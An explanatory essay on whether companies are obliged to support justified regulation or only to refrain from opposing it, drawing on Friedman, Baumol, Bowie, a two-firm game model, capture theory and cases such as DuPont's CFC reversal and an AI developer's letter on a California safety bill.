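# Whether Companies Must Support Regulation or Only Refrain from Opposing It

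## What it means to oppose, accept or support a regulation

Suppose a company makes electric heaters and could fit each one with a switch that cuts the power before a fire starts, but the switch would raise the price. A rival sells heaters without it, shoppers cannot easily tell the two products apart, and the company expects to lose much of its business if it alone fits the switch. A law requiring the switch in every heater would remove the rival's price advantage. Philosophers and scholars of business ethics disagree about what the company is obligated to do while legislators consider such a law. On one view, it may keep selling heaters without the switch while that remains legal, but it must not try to stop the law. On a stronger view, it must help get the law passed.

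### Market failure and common rules

*Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute Brookings, defines regulation as rules on the conduct of people or firms, backed by government penalties. The rules may come from a legislature, an agency or a court. The heater law would set common rules, meaning requirements that apply equally to all competitors in a market.

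Economists usually justify such rules by citing a market failure, a case in which competition produces an outcome that could be changed to benefit some people without making anyone worse off. Brookings lists four sources: excessive market power, sellers who know more than buyers, overuse of a resource that nobody owns, and externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. The standard example is a factory whose chemical waste harms a fishery downstream. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the dead fish, so the factory pollutes too much. The heater market fails in two of these ways, because buyers cannot judge the fire risk and a fire can spread to neighbours who never bought a heater.

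Regulation can fail too. One way is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. An established firm may, for instance, win rules that keep newcomers out. Brookings presents a mixed American record. The 1990 trading programme for the pollutants behind acid rain cost power plants about 83% less than expected, and its benefits outweighed its costs by around 40 to 1. But federal environmental reviews take a median of 3.5 years and have held up clean energy projects. The duties in dispute therefore concern only *justified* regulation. A company does nothing wrong by fighting a law that would do more harm than good, but it is a poor judge of which laws those are when its own profits are at stake.

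### What it means for a company to have a duty

If a company has a duty, it acts wrongly, as a company, when it fails to fulfill that duty, and others may fairly blame it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Business Ethics* (Moriarty 2021) traces the dispute over whether companies can have duties at all to the late 1970s. Peter French argued that firms are morally responsible because they have internal procedures for making decisions and act on intentions. Manuel Velasquez replied that a firm's members bring about whatever it does, so the responsibility is theirs. Christian List and Philip Pettit later argued that a group's decision can differ from its members' decisions, which would make the group itself responsible for it. John Hasnas thinks the question matters little, since society can regulate firms and make them pay for harm either way.

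Hasnas's point applies fairly well to politics. If companies cannot have duties, "the company must not oppose the bill" is shorthand for saying that its directors, managers and lobbyists must not use its money to oppose the bill.

A more important distinction is between negative duties, which are duties not to do something, such as harm, and positive duties, which are duties to do something, such as help. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, put the negative duties not to pollute and not to exploit workers or customers among the most widely accepted demands on business. Their examples of positive duties, such as rescuing people from harm or promoting justice where a firm operates, are proposals from particular philosophers. A duty not to oppose a regulation is negative and a duty to support it is positive, so anyone who argues that companies must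 support regulation has more to prove.

### From honesty to acting alone

Lobbying is trying to influence legislation or regulation by contacting the people who make it. Corporate political activity is everything a firm does to influence public policy, including lobbying, election spending and work through trade associations. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), which OECD member governments adopted as a standard, treats both as legitimate ways to inform public decisions.

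The least demanding duty is to avoid deceiving or corrupting lawmakers. The OECD standard lists "covert, deceptive or misleading evidence or data" and hiding where the influence comes from among the practices that can lead to undue influence. A heater company breaks this duty if it hides its own fire tests, but not if it publishes them and argues openly that the switch costs too much, even if that argument defeats the bill.

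The duty of non-opposition goes further. It forbids a company to block, weaken or delay a justified regulation, whether directly or through others, and even an honest campaign can breach it. *Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of why firms support climate legislation, describes how Noranda Aluminum opposed a 2009 bill in the US Congress to cap carbon emissions and let firms trade permits. Noranda publicly threatened to move to Mexico and lobbied lawmakers to vote against the bill, whereas its competitor Alcoa had long argued for effective climate policy. If the bill was justified, Noranda breached the duty even if its threat was sincere. A company that accepts this duty may still sell the cheap heater until the law takes effect, and it need not speak in favour of the law.

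Under the duty of support, by contrast, a company must actively help a justified regulation pass, for example by testifying, providing evidence or endorsing it. Favouring the regulation is not enough. The Association of California School Administrators makes a similar distinction in its *Legislative Policy Committee Positions* (2010), where "approve" means that the association favours a bill but does not want to put in the time and energy that "support" requires. That effort is one reason companies hold back, since a firm that leaves the lobbying to others gets the same law.

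The most demanding duty is to act alone, by fitting the switch before any law exists. This duty is separate from the duty to support regulation, because it concerns the product rather than politics. A company might fit the switch and ignore the bill, or testify for the bill while still selling heaters without the switch. The second course is not necessarily hypocritical, though it looks that way. The reasons depend on the arithmetic of competition, which is covered below.

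### Hard cases

*Silence.* A company that says nothing fulfills a duty not to oppose regulation, but not a duty to support it. Researchers also distinguish silence from opposition. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, sorts business strategies on environmental policy into opposition, hedging, support and non-participation, and explains a firm's choice by whether the policy would help or hurt it and how much regulatory pressure it perceives. InfluenceMap, a think tank that grades companies on climate lobbying, explains in its *Comments and Questions* that it gives no overall grade for a company's own lobbying if the company barely engages. But silence is harder to excuse when the company holds facts that legislators need. If a committee asks how often heaters catch fire and the only firm with good data declines to answer, the refusal may delay the bill as surely as a letter opposing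 it would.

Outsiders can have trouble telling silence from quiet opposition. Some American states make this easier by requiring lobbyists to declare a side. Reinvent Albany (2026), a New York watchdog group, found such rules in Nebraska and Wisconsin. Without such a record, a private meeting leaves little evidence of which side a company took.

In July 2024 Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), sent a letter headed "Support if amended" about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety (Anthropic, 2024). The company wrote that it did not support the bill in its current form but would if legislators made all its proposed changes, which included dropping a new state agency and sharply limiting enforcement before any harm occurred. If they made only some of the changes, it "may or may not" support the bill.

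A letter that offers conditional support can be classed in different ways. Under the California State Senate's *Position Letters*, a committee's analysis of a bill notes only letters that plainly support or oppose the current text, so a conditional letter counts for neither side. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* uses a five-point scale from +2 for strong support to −2 for opposition, and scores support with major conditions that would weaken a proposal at −1. This scale is closer to what matters morally, because the score depends on what the conditions would do. An amendment that keeps the protection and lowers its cost is compatible with every duty on the list. If an amendment lowers the protection, the company has to show that the stronger text was unjustified. Anthropic did argue this, saying that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked well enough to prescribe them.

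Legislators then adopted many of the changes and left out many others, and in August Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. That assessment is useful evidence for a governor and partly supports the bill. The company's later statement that it "is endorsing SB 53", another California bill, expresses support more clearly.

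Whether a company that backs a weaker bill is supporting or opposing regulation depends on what law would probably have passed without its intervention. Suppose the heater company backs a rival bill that requires only a warning label. If the switch bill has no chance, the company is supporting the best law available. If the switch bill might pass, and the label bill gives wavering legislators a reason to drop it, the company is opposing regulation while appearing to favour it. InfluenceMap guards against a version of this problem by measuring companies against a government's proposal only while the text remains close to its original intent, so that a firm cannot help to weaken a bill and then earn a high score for endorsing the result.

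*A trade association that opposes.* The duty of non-opposition covers what a company does through others, so a firm cannot meet it by keeping quiet while its subscription pays for a campaign against the bill. Its share of the blame depends on its part in the association. InfluenceMap rates the tie between company and association from 1 to 10. The rating is higher if the company sits on the board or the association has few members, and lower if the company has clearly disagreed in public. These factors seem right as a moral guide too. A minor member of a large federation can probably meet the duty by dissenting in public, whereas a company whose chief executive chairs the association should change the association's position or leave. Either course has drawbacks for the company. According to *Breaking Ranks*, a study of business coalitions and climate policy, relations inside a coalition can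 lead member firms into "strategic opposition" to environmental policy.

### Two firms, safe or fast

A simple model shows why a firm might want a law but not voluntarily do what it would require. Two firms each choose "safe" or "fast" without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one firm's profit in each case, and the same profits apply to its rival.

| | Both safe | Firm fast, rival safe | Firm safe, rival fast | Both fast |
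|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty of 2 on "fast" | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| No rule, smaller gain from being fast alone | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Without a rule, the firm earns 4 by being fast and 3 by being safe if the rival is safe. If the rival is fast, the firm earns 1 by being fast and 0 by being safe. The firm does better by being fast in both cases, and so does the rival, so both choose fast and earn 1, although they would each earn 3 if both were safe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the starkest form of a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not contributing although all would be better off if all contributed.

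Trusting its rival does not change the firm's best choice. Suppose the firm thinks the rival will be safe with probability *q*. Being safe then earns the firm 3*q* on average, and being fast earns 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*. Being fast earns exactly 1 more whatever the value of *q*, even if the firm fully believes the rival's promise to be safe.

A penalty of 2 on "fast" makes "safe" the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a safe rival, the firm now earns 3 by being safe and 2 by being fast, and against a fast rival it earns 0 by being safe and −1 by being fast. Both firms therefore choose safe, each earns 3, and nobody pays the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, so a penalty of 2 still works if inspectors catch slightly more than half of all violations.

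Each firm therefore gains from the law. Without it, a firm that turns safe while its rival stays fast drops from 1 to 0, and the rival rises from 1 to 4. This is why a company can sincerely ask for a rule that it does not yet follow. In the model, a less sincere company would ask for a penalty that applies only to its rival. The rival would then play safe, and the exempt firm could play fast and get 4.

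The numbers include only profits. Including the neighbours' burnt flats would strengthen the case for the law, but not the firms' own interest in it. When the harm falls mostly on outsiders, two fast firms may well earn more than two safe ones, in which case the law would reduce both firms' profits. The duty not to oppose regulation is most demanding for companies in that situation.

Now suppose a firm that is fast alone earns 2 instead of 4, perhaps because buyers have begun to notice which heaters catch fire. Against a safe rival, a firm now earns 3 by being safe and 2 by being fast. Against a fast rival, it still earns 0 by being safe and 1 by being fast. Each firm wants to do whatever the other does, which game theorists call an assurance game. Being safe earns 3*q* on average and being fast earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so safe is the better choice once *q* exceeds one half. Inspections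 that each firm trusts would be enough without any penalty, and so would a law that only made both publish their test results. One firm could also make both safe by irreversibly committing to safety first, because its rival would then earn more by following. In the original game, the rival would respond to the same commitment by going fast and earning 4.

Silver and Garofalo caution that identifying the strategic game a firm is in does not explain why the firm should escape blame for its actions. The game's payoffs do affect what the firm should ask of legislators. A company that says it cannot slow down for safety while its rival moves fast may need a penalty that applies to both, or only proof of what the rival is doing. The company is often best placed to know which it needs.

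## Friedman, Baumol and Bowie on companies and the laws that bind them, 1970 to 2013

The modern debate over what companies owe society usually starts from *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay that the economist Milton Friedman published in the New York Times Magazine in September 1970. Friedman (1970) argued that executives should leave social goals to government, but he said little about whether they may try to influence what government does. Later writers disagreed on that point. The economist William Baumol concluded that a responsible firm should seek regulation of its own industry, but the philosopher Norman Bowie concluded that a firm should not interfere while citizens decide.

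### Friedman's two arguments

In Friedman's account, an executive works for the company's owners, who generally want "as much money as possible while conforming to the basic rules" of society, including ethical custom as well as law. An executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires, and further than is good for the company, is spending other people's money. It comes from shareholders if profits fall, customers if prices rise, and employees if wages fall. A sole proprietor is free to make the same cuts because the money is his own.

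Readers mostly remember Friedman's essay for its argument about shareholders, but Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, points out that a different argument takes up more of it. Friedman argued that an executive who makes shareholders or customers pay for a public purpose is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it. Elections, separated powers and courts constrain governments when they do this, but not an executive whom shareholders chose to run a business. Friedman concluded that such executives effectively become civil servants, and that a free society must select its civil servants "through a political process". He meant this as a reason to reject corporate social responsibility altogether, since he regarded political control of business decisions as socialism. Bennett thinks the worry about unelected managers is sound whatever one thinks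 of socialism.

Friedman's essay gives no general answer on whether a company may try to change the rules. In its best-known sentence, he lets business pursue profit as long as it follows "the rules of the game", which he explained as open competition without deception or fraud. *The Expansion of Corporate Responsibility* (2020) criticises advocates of profit maximisation for quoting the first half of that sentence and ignoring the rules, which political processes and regulation determine. This criticism is fair, but a firm could obey every rule and still spend heavily on trying to change them.

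The shareholder argument seems to permit opposition to a good law, and sometimes to require it. Suppose defeating the heater law would cost the company $1 million in lobbying and save it $10 million. An executive who declines to lobby gives up $9 million of the owners' money for the benefit of strangers, which Friedman told executives not to do. He also accepted that a large local employer might serve its own long-run interest by spending money to improve the community's government. By the same reasoning, a company should support a law that raises its profits. In the two-firm model above, each firm earned 1 without a rule and 3 with one, so the owners of both would want their managers to ask for the rule. The shareholder argument conflicts with the public interest when a justified law would reduce profits, as it may when most of the harm falls on outsiders.

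The democratic argument gives less support to companies that oppose regulation. If executives may ignore public goals because elected bodies look after them, a company that uses its wealth to defeat a popular law weakens the arrangement it relies on. Friedman accused the advocates of social responsibility of seeking by "undemocratic procedures" what they could not get by democratic ones, and critics of corporate lobbying make a similar accusation. But a company that lobbies still has to persuade the legislators who decide, while a company that spends its shareholders' money on cleaner air makes the decision itself. By this standard, testifying in favour of the heater law is easier to defend than fitting the switch voluntarily.

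Friedman discussed one case of business support for regulation, and he condemned it. Many businessmen were then calling for wage and price controls, which he thought would destroy the market system if they worked. He called their support a "suicidal impulse". But he objected to the policy itself, so his objection gives no reason to stay silent about a regulation that actually corrects a market failure.

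### Arrow, Baumol and the limits of acting alone

Friedman noticed that competition limits how generous an executive can be. Shareholders may dismiss him, and customers may leave for a firm with fewer scruples. He counted this as a virtue, because people can then do good only at their own expense. For economists who studied market failure, it was also a problem, because the same competition puts a firm at a disadvantage if it reduces the harm it does to others.

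Kenneth Arrow, who had helped to build the modern theory of competitive markets, set out in *The Organization of Economic Activity* the conditions under which the price system allocates resources efficiently and those under which it fails. In a 1973 article on social responsibility and economic efficiency, he applied this reasoning to the firm. He argued that profit-seeking does not serve the public well when a firm pollutes or knows much more than its customers about what it sells. Regulation, taxes, legal liability and ethical codes that firms generally accept can each help, although Arrow expected such codes to work only if they were limited in scope.

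Cato and Lutz (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies*, find the same idea throughout Arrow's work. He thought that moral obligations and social norms were very important for overcoming market failures, and that public policy and norms could influence each other. A duty not to oppose regulation would be such a norm. A legislature can hardly forbid companies to argue against its bills, so any restraint would have to come partly from a shared sense of what is acceptable. But a firm can gain by breaking a voluntary code while its rivals comply, as in the two-firm model.

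Baumol took up that weakness in an essay, "Business Responsibility and Economic Behavior", which he presented at a conference at the Russell Sage Foundation in New York in March 1972. Phelps (1975) published it in *Altruism, Morality, and Economic Theory*, with comments by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In 1991 Baumol and Batey Blackman returned to the subject at book length in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*. They proposed that perfect competition encourages lower-quality products and makes it hard for firms to be socially responsible. Part of the book deals with "pricing devices to aid the invisible hand", meaning charges and similar tools that make harmful conduct expensive.

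Baumol explained the political side of his view most plainly in an essay written after 2010. He recalled a lunch with a senior manager at a firm that heavily polluted nearby waterways. The manager's daughter denounced him at breakfast every morning for despoiling the environment, and he admitted that she had a point. But his competitors polluted the same river. If his firm alone paid for proper pollution control, they would undercut its prices and drive it out of business, and the river would stay dirty. Baumol agreed, and urged him to press members of Congress and the environmental regulator for rules that would bind his firm and its rivals alike.

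Baumol made an early and fairly direct argument for the duty to support regulation. He held that firms which cause harm ought to do something about it, that a firm in a competitive market cannot do much alone, and that rules for the whole industry can. If all three claims are true, a firm that wants to meet its obligation has to seek those rules. Baumol said that a manager in this position "must seek effective regulations", perhaps designed with the industry's full participation, so her duty to repair the harm becomes, in practice, a duty to engage in politics.

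The claim that acting alone achieves nothing is the most open to doubt. Ten equal mills on a river might each discharge 10 tonnes of waste a year, or 100 tonnes in all. If one mill installs equipment that removes all its waste and keeps its customers, the total falls to 90 tonnes. If it loses half its customers to the other nine, they produce more and the total is 95. If it loses every customer to them, the total returns to 100. Baumol's manager expected to lose everything, which is plausible for a standard product sold on price. A firm with loyal customers, a patent or unusually high profits is better able to act alone, and it cannot excuse its own pollution merely by calling for a law.

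Baumol's advice that the manager lobby also seems to conflict with his objection, shared with Friedman, to managers who spend "other people's money" on causes they favour. He was especially worried about corporate political donations after the US Supreme Court's 2010 decision on campaign spending. The advice and the objection are compatible if the lobbying serves the firm's legitimate interests, because Baumol allowed spending of that kind. The river rule might serve those interests by letting the firm clean up without losing its market. His advice is less help to a firm that would lose money under the rule and whose owners do not care about the river. He thought preaching to such people was pointless and preferred to change their financial incentives, through taxes on damaging activities or tradable licences to pollute.

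Baumol's preference for prices was not absolute. Oates and Baumol, in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, called the economic case for charges on pollution "very compelling" in principle, but noted that the available methods range from outright prohibition to appeals for voluntary compliance. Companies can also support regulation without campaigning for it. Buckley, in *Can corporations contribute directly to society?*, argues that regulation helps to level the playing field but needs accurate and timely information, which firms can and should supply. This is a smaller demand than Baumol's, since the polluting manager could meet it by telling the regulator what pollution control would cost and what it would remove, without asking for any particular rule.

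### Bowie's 1990 position

Norman Bowie gave the opposite advice in "Morality, Money, and Motor Cars", written for a 1990 business ethics conference at Bentley College. W. Michael Hoffman, one of the organisers, had also invited Kenneth Goodpaster. Bowie wanted to set himself apart from Goodpaster and from most philosophers working on business and the environment, so he wrote in the spirit of Friedman. To his surprise, the paper became perhaps the most reprinted piece of his career.

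Bowie argued that business has no obligation to protect the environment beyond what the law requires, but does have a moral obligation not to intervene in politics "to defeat or weaken environmental legislation". He did not claim that whatever is legal is ethical. He held that firms must still obey the law, tell the truth and avoid negligence, and that much of the damage business does to the environment comes from breaking these ordinary duties. He also allowed that firms might have a duty to educate consumers.

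Bowie supported the first half with an analogy to cars. Driving kills many people, and manufacturers could prevent some of the deaths by building safer cars, but society accepts some risk in exchange for cheap transport. Bowie argued that a manufacturer does not have to build the safest car it can, because a person or firm can only be obliged to do what it is able to do, and competition limits what a firm is able to do. In his view, if the safest possible car costs so much that it threatens the company's survival, the company is not able to build it. He applied the same reasoning to pollution.

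Bowie then considered the duty to prevent harm, which on a common view arises when there is a need, the agent is close to the problem and able to help, and nobody else will. He thought that competition usually leaves business unable to help, and that business is not the last resort in any case because government can act. Baumol began from the same fact about competition but concluded that it changes how a firm should meet its obligation, rather than largely removing the obligation, as Bowie thought.

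The second half of the thesis rests on two arguments. One concerns the way politicians think. Teaching notes on the article, headed *Norman Bowie, Morality, Money, and Motor Cars*, summarise it as follows: environmental laws impose immediate costs on a few people and bring benefits to many people in the future, so politicians who want re-election have little reason to pass them. Business opposition makes a bad situation worse. The other argument accuses business of inconsistency, and Bowie set it out in five steps:

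1. Business says that it has no special duty to the environment because it is willing to respond to what consumers want.
2. Externalities and public goods prevent consumers from expressing what they want through the market. (A public good is one that people can enjoy without paying for it, such as clean air.)
3. Politics is the only other workable place for them to express it.
4. When business intervenes in politics, it interferes with that expression.
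5. Intervention is therefore inconsistent with the defence in step 1, and business should not intervene.

*Step 1* applies only to firms that use this defence. A company could say instead that it serves its shareholders, or that it cannot afford to do more, and then lobby without contradicting itself. Bowie's own case for releasing firms from further duties depends heavily on what they can afford, so he gives them a second defence that does not mention consumers. The step is more persuasive as a point about justification. A firm that sells a product it knows to be harmful needs to justify doing so, and companies usually say that people want the product.

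Step 2 is good economics, but it undermines the first half of Bowie's thesis, which takes people's purchases as evidence that they accept the harm from legal pollution. *Norman Bowie, Morality, Money, and Motor Cars* points out that each shopper does best if others pay extra for the cleaner product while she buys the cheap one, so her purchase does not show that she accepts the pollution. Bowie later cited the snack maker Frito-Lay, which introduced a biodegradable bag for its Sun Chips and dropped it for nearly all of the range after customers complained about the noise and sales fell. The episode shows that shoppers would not individually put up with a loud bag, but not how they would have voted on a rule covering every bag in the shop.

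*Step 3* assumes that politics can register preferences that the market misses. Arrow's best-known result gives some reason for caution. As Cato and Lutz explain, he proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet four modest conditions. It must work for every combination of preferences, respect unanimous agreement, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. But the difficulty can disappear when people's preferences are similar enough in structure. Suppose three voters are choosing a pollution limit of 10, 20 or 30 tonnes. Each has a different favourite and likes a limit less the further it is from that favourite. The 20-tonne limit then beats each of the others by two votes to one. Majority voting gives a clear answer, so step 3 looks sound for a single limit. A bill that combines limits,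 subsidies and exemptions may have no such stable majority behind it.

This step has a more practical gap. People downstream in another country and people not yet born suffer from pollution but cannot vote on it, even in an undistorted election. A company that gives evidence about the damage may help them more than one that says nothing.

*Step 4* is the weakest, because whether a company interferes with citizens' choices depends on what it does. A company that truthfully tells a committee the heater switch will add $40 to the price helps voters and legislators make a better choice, while one that hides test results, or threatens to close a factory it has no plan to close, makes their choice worse. Large campaigns of honest argument fall somewhere in between, because they can crowd out people who have less money to spend. Bowie even suggested that business restraint seemed necessary for adequate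 environmental law and might be sufficient. Any good environmental law that a legislature has passed over industry's objections counts against the claim that restraint is necessary.

*Step 5* does not quite follow even if the other steps are true, because a firm can resolve the inconsistency in two ways. It can stop lobbying, as Bowie wanted, or it can keep lobbying and accept that it has special duties to the environment, which means going beyond the law in its own conduct. Most companies that fight environmental rules do so to avoid the cost of meeting them, so very few will want to go beyond the law.

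Bowie limited the whole duty to the environment and left business free to pursue its interests on tariffs, labour policy and monetary policy. His reasons are hard to confine to the environment. The heater law, too, corrects an externality, and its costs fall immediately on a few manufacturers while its benefits are spread over many households. Joseph Heath later defended a rule against opposing any regulation that corrects a market failure.

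### Hoffman's reply

The following year, in *Business and Environmental Ethics*, Hoffman rejected both parts of the division of labour that Bowie had proposed. He argued that business has obligations to protect the environment beyond what the law requires, and that it should cooperate with government in establishing environmental regulation. He wanted companies to show moral leadership. His position combines the duties to act alone and to support common rules, which section 1 treated separately.

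Hoffman also warned against justifying this leadership with the slogan that good ethics is good business. Suppose the heater company backs the switch law only because it expects to profit from its lead in making switches. If it loses that lead, it has an equally good reason to weaken the law. A duty to support the law must still apply after that change, which is why it demands more than the advice Baumol gave his lunch companion.

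Hoffman's cooperation and Baumol's industry participation both carry a risk. A firm that helps to write a rule is well placed to write it in its own favour, and regulatory capture often begins with regulators' need for companies' expertise. Bowie's rule avoids this danger by keeping companies out of the drafting, but it also deprives regulators of what the companies know.

### Bowie's 2013 revision

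Bowie returned to the article in 2013 and conceded that his ban on lobbying had been too broad. He wrote that such a norm would not be accepted in the United States, where the law gives companies extensive free speech rights. He also thought businesspeople had some reasonable objections to the ban, and he tested two of them.

Bowie tentatively held that business has a right to insist that regulations apply to everyone in the industry, because anything else would be unfair. A manufacturer might appeal to this right if strict domestic rules would give foreign competitors an advantage. Bowie rejected a similar complaint from a coal-burning electricity company that rules against acid rain would help natural gas and solar power. The coal company had been imposing a cost on society without paying for it, so it had never deserved the advantage it stood to lose.

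His new rule is based on that idea of undeserved advantage. A firm may not lobby against an environmental law to keep a benefit that comes from imposing uncompensated costs on others. It may lobby against a law if it reasonably believes that the law would put it at an unfair disadvantage and the law does not correct an externality from which the firm has benefited. Even then, it must rely on scientifically verifiable evidence and must not use campaign contributions to buy access. It should also report opposing views accurately and consider the common good.

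The rule does not fit neatly with the first of the two examples. A domestic steelmaker might face a carbon limit that exempts imported steel. Because the limit corrects an externality from which the steelmaker has benefited, the rule forbids it to lobby against the limit. Yet Bowie said that it may insist on equal coverage. The sensible reading is that the steelmaker may ask legislators to extend the limit to imports, but not to drop it. This comes close to permitting support for common rules, though Bowie did not make such support a duty. It also leaves room for abuse, because a company can demand coverage that it knows no national legislature can deliver, and then present the gap as a reason to do nothing.

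In other parts of the revision, Bowie asked more of business than he had in the original. He now said definitely that some companies must educate their customers. A company has this duty when it sells both cleaner and dirtier products and its customers mostly choose the dirtier ones because they do not know about the harm. It should also direct its research towards making the cleaner product, such as a biodegradable fertiliser, cheaper. Bowie thought legislators also have a duty not to vote on environmental bills simply according to what powerful people in their districts want.

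### The Kantian arguments, and their effect on support

Bowie had spent much of his career applying Immanuel Kant's ethics to business, and his 1990 article fit poorly with that work. Marc Cohen and John Dienhart tried to reconcile the two in 2012, and Bowie endorsed both of their arguments.

Cohen and Dienhart's first argument uses the philosopher Mark Sagoff's distinction between what people want as consumers and what they judge right as citizens. Someone may enjoy skiing and still vote to keep a mountain free of ski slopes. Cohen and Dienhart held that when business interferes in politics, it can compromise people's freedom to make such decisions together. It then fails to treat them as ends in themselves, Kant's term for beings who set their own purposes. The argument improves on Bowie's third step because it doesn't treat politics as another market. It is convincing against deception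 and pressure but less so against open argument, since a company that gives citizens its reasons and leaves them to decide seems to respect their judgement.

The second argument starts from property. If one person owns a field, everyone else loses the freedom to use it, and in Kant's theory this is legitimate only if all could rationally agree to the system. People who bear the costs of other people's pollution would have no reason to agree, so a market economy depends on eliminating externalities. Cohen and Dienhart concluded that business must stay out of the process by which society eliminates them. That conclusion is doubtful, because if a company's right to its own property depends on removing these costs, it has a strong reason to help remove them. The premises seem to favour Baumol's manager, who writes to Congress, over a manager who stays silent.

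That difficulty affects all the arguments for keeping business out of politics. Bowie used his argument to condemn companies that defeat or weaken environmental laws, but its fourth step refers to business intervention of any kind. If lobbying against a law distorts what citizens want, so can lobbying for it. For example, a heater company that owns the patent on the switch might persuade legislators to require it in heaters that are already safe. The same holds for the Kantian claim about citizens' freedom and for Friedman's complaint about unelected civil servants, which later critics of corporate political activity developed on democratic grounds. Anyone who uses these arguments to defend a duty not to oppose regulation will struggle to add a duty to support it.

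Bowie's point about politicians does treat support and opposition differently. If the three voters would settle on a limit of 20 tonnes, but politicians worried about the next election would set it at 30, a company that lobbies for 40 moves the law further from what voters want, and one that lobbies for 20 moves it closer. This justifies support only as a correction, since a company that pushed the limit down to 10 would also be overriding the voters. Baumol's argument treats them differently too, because it starts from the harm the firm is doing and looks for a way to stop it. Neither argument requires the company to spend money on elections or dominate the debate. The polluting manager could tell legislators what his firm discharges, what it would cost to stop, and that he would welcome a rule binding every mill on the river, all within the limits Bowie set on lobbying in 2013.

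## Companies that backed regulation of ozone, tobacco and carbon emissions since 1986

Baumol's manager wanted a rule for the river so that his firm could stop polluting without losing customers. A company may also want a rule because it will hurt competitors, keep newcomers out or create demand for what the company sells. Economists described these motives in the 1970s and early 1980s. The same motives, along with better ones, were present when DuPont, Philip Morris and a group of large carbon emitters later campaigned for laws that they or their industries had once fought.

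### Three economic arguments for suspicion

The economist George Stigler thought that both Friedman's colleagues and his critics had misunderstood the purpose of regulation. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can ask the state for cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash that it did not have to share with newcomers.

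Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results suggest that railways and farmers influenced the limits, but a legislature that only wanted to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks where roads were better.

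Readers usually credit Stigler with the theory of regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase in his article. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary listed overclaiming first among his mistakes. That criticism seems right, because Stigler himself allowed for rules that plainly burden an industry, and a few examples of industries acquiring regulation cannot show how common this is. Critics have since raised the suspicion of regulatory capture about AI developers that ask for regulation.

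Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, went to Washington expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compared them to bootleggers who favoured laws closing bars on Sundays because they sold more illegal liquor while the bars were shut. Baptists campaigned for the same laws because they disapproved of drinking. By 1999, according to *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, scholars had applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. The idea explains how a bad rule can attract respectable support, but good rules can also have self-interested supporters.

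Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm profits from a measure that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule adds 1 to a large firm's cost per unit and 3 to a small rival's. If the market price rises by 2, the large firm earns 1 more per unit and the rival earns 1 less. If the large firm used to earn 5 per unit on 1,000 units, or 5,000 in all, it now earns 6 per unit and makes more in total as long as it sells more than about 833 units.

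If the price rose by only 0.5, both firms would lose. Salop and Scheffman's condition for the large firm to profit is that the price at which it can sell its existing output must rise by more than its average cost does. The price rises most when buyers are reluctant to do without the product, and not at all if they would stop buying it at the slightest increase. When the condition holds, the large firm profits immediately, whereas trying to ruin the rival by cutting prices would involve a period of losses.

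This arithmetic leaves out the harm the rule prevents. If each unit made without the rule does 5 worth of damage to strangers, the rule is worth its cost for both firms, and the large firm's extra profit is no reason to reject it.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont responded by helping to pay for research, asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results, and warning that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed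 a significant threat to health or the environment.

DuPont opposed regulation for more than a decade. In 1979 the company still insisted that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile history by Greenpeace. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist them. It then stopped funding its research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for a new chemical while they could still buy the old one.

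In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers accepted their advice that production should not increase further, and that September the company publicly backed an international limit.

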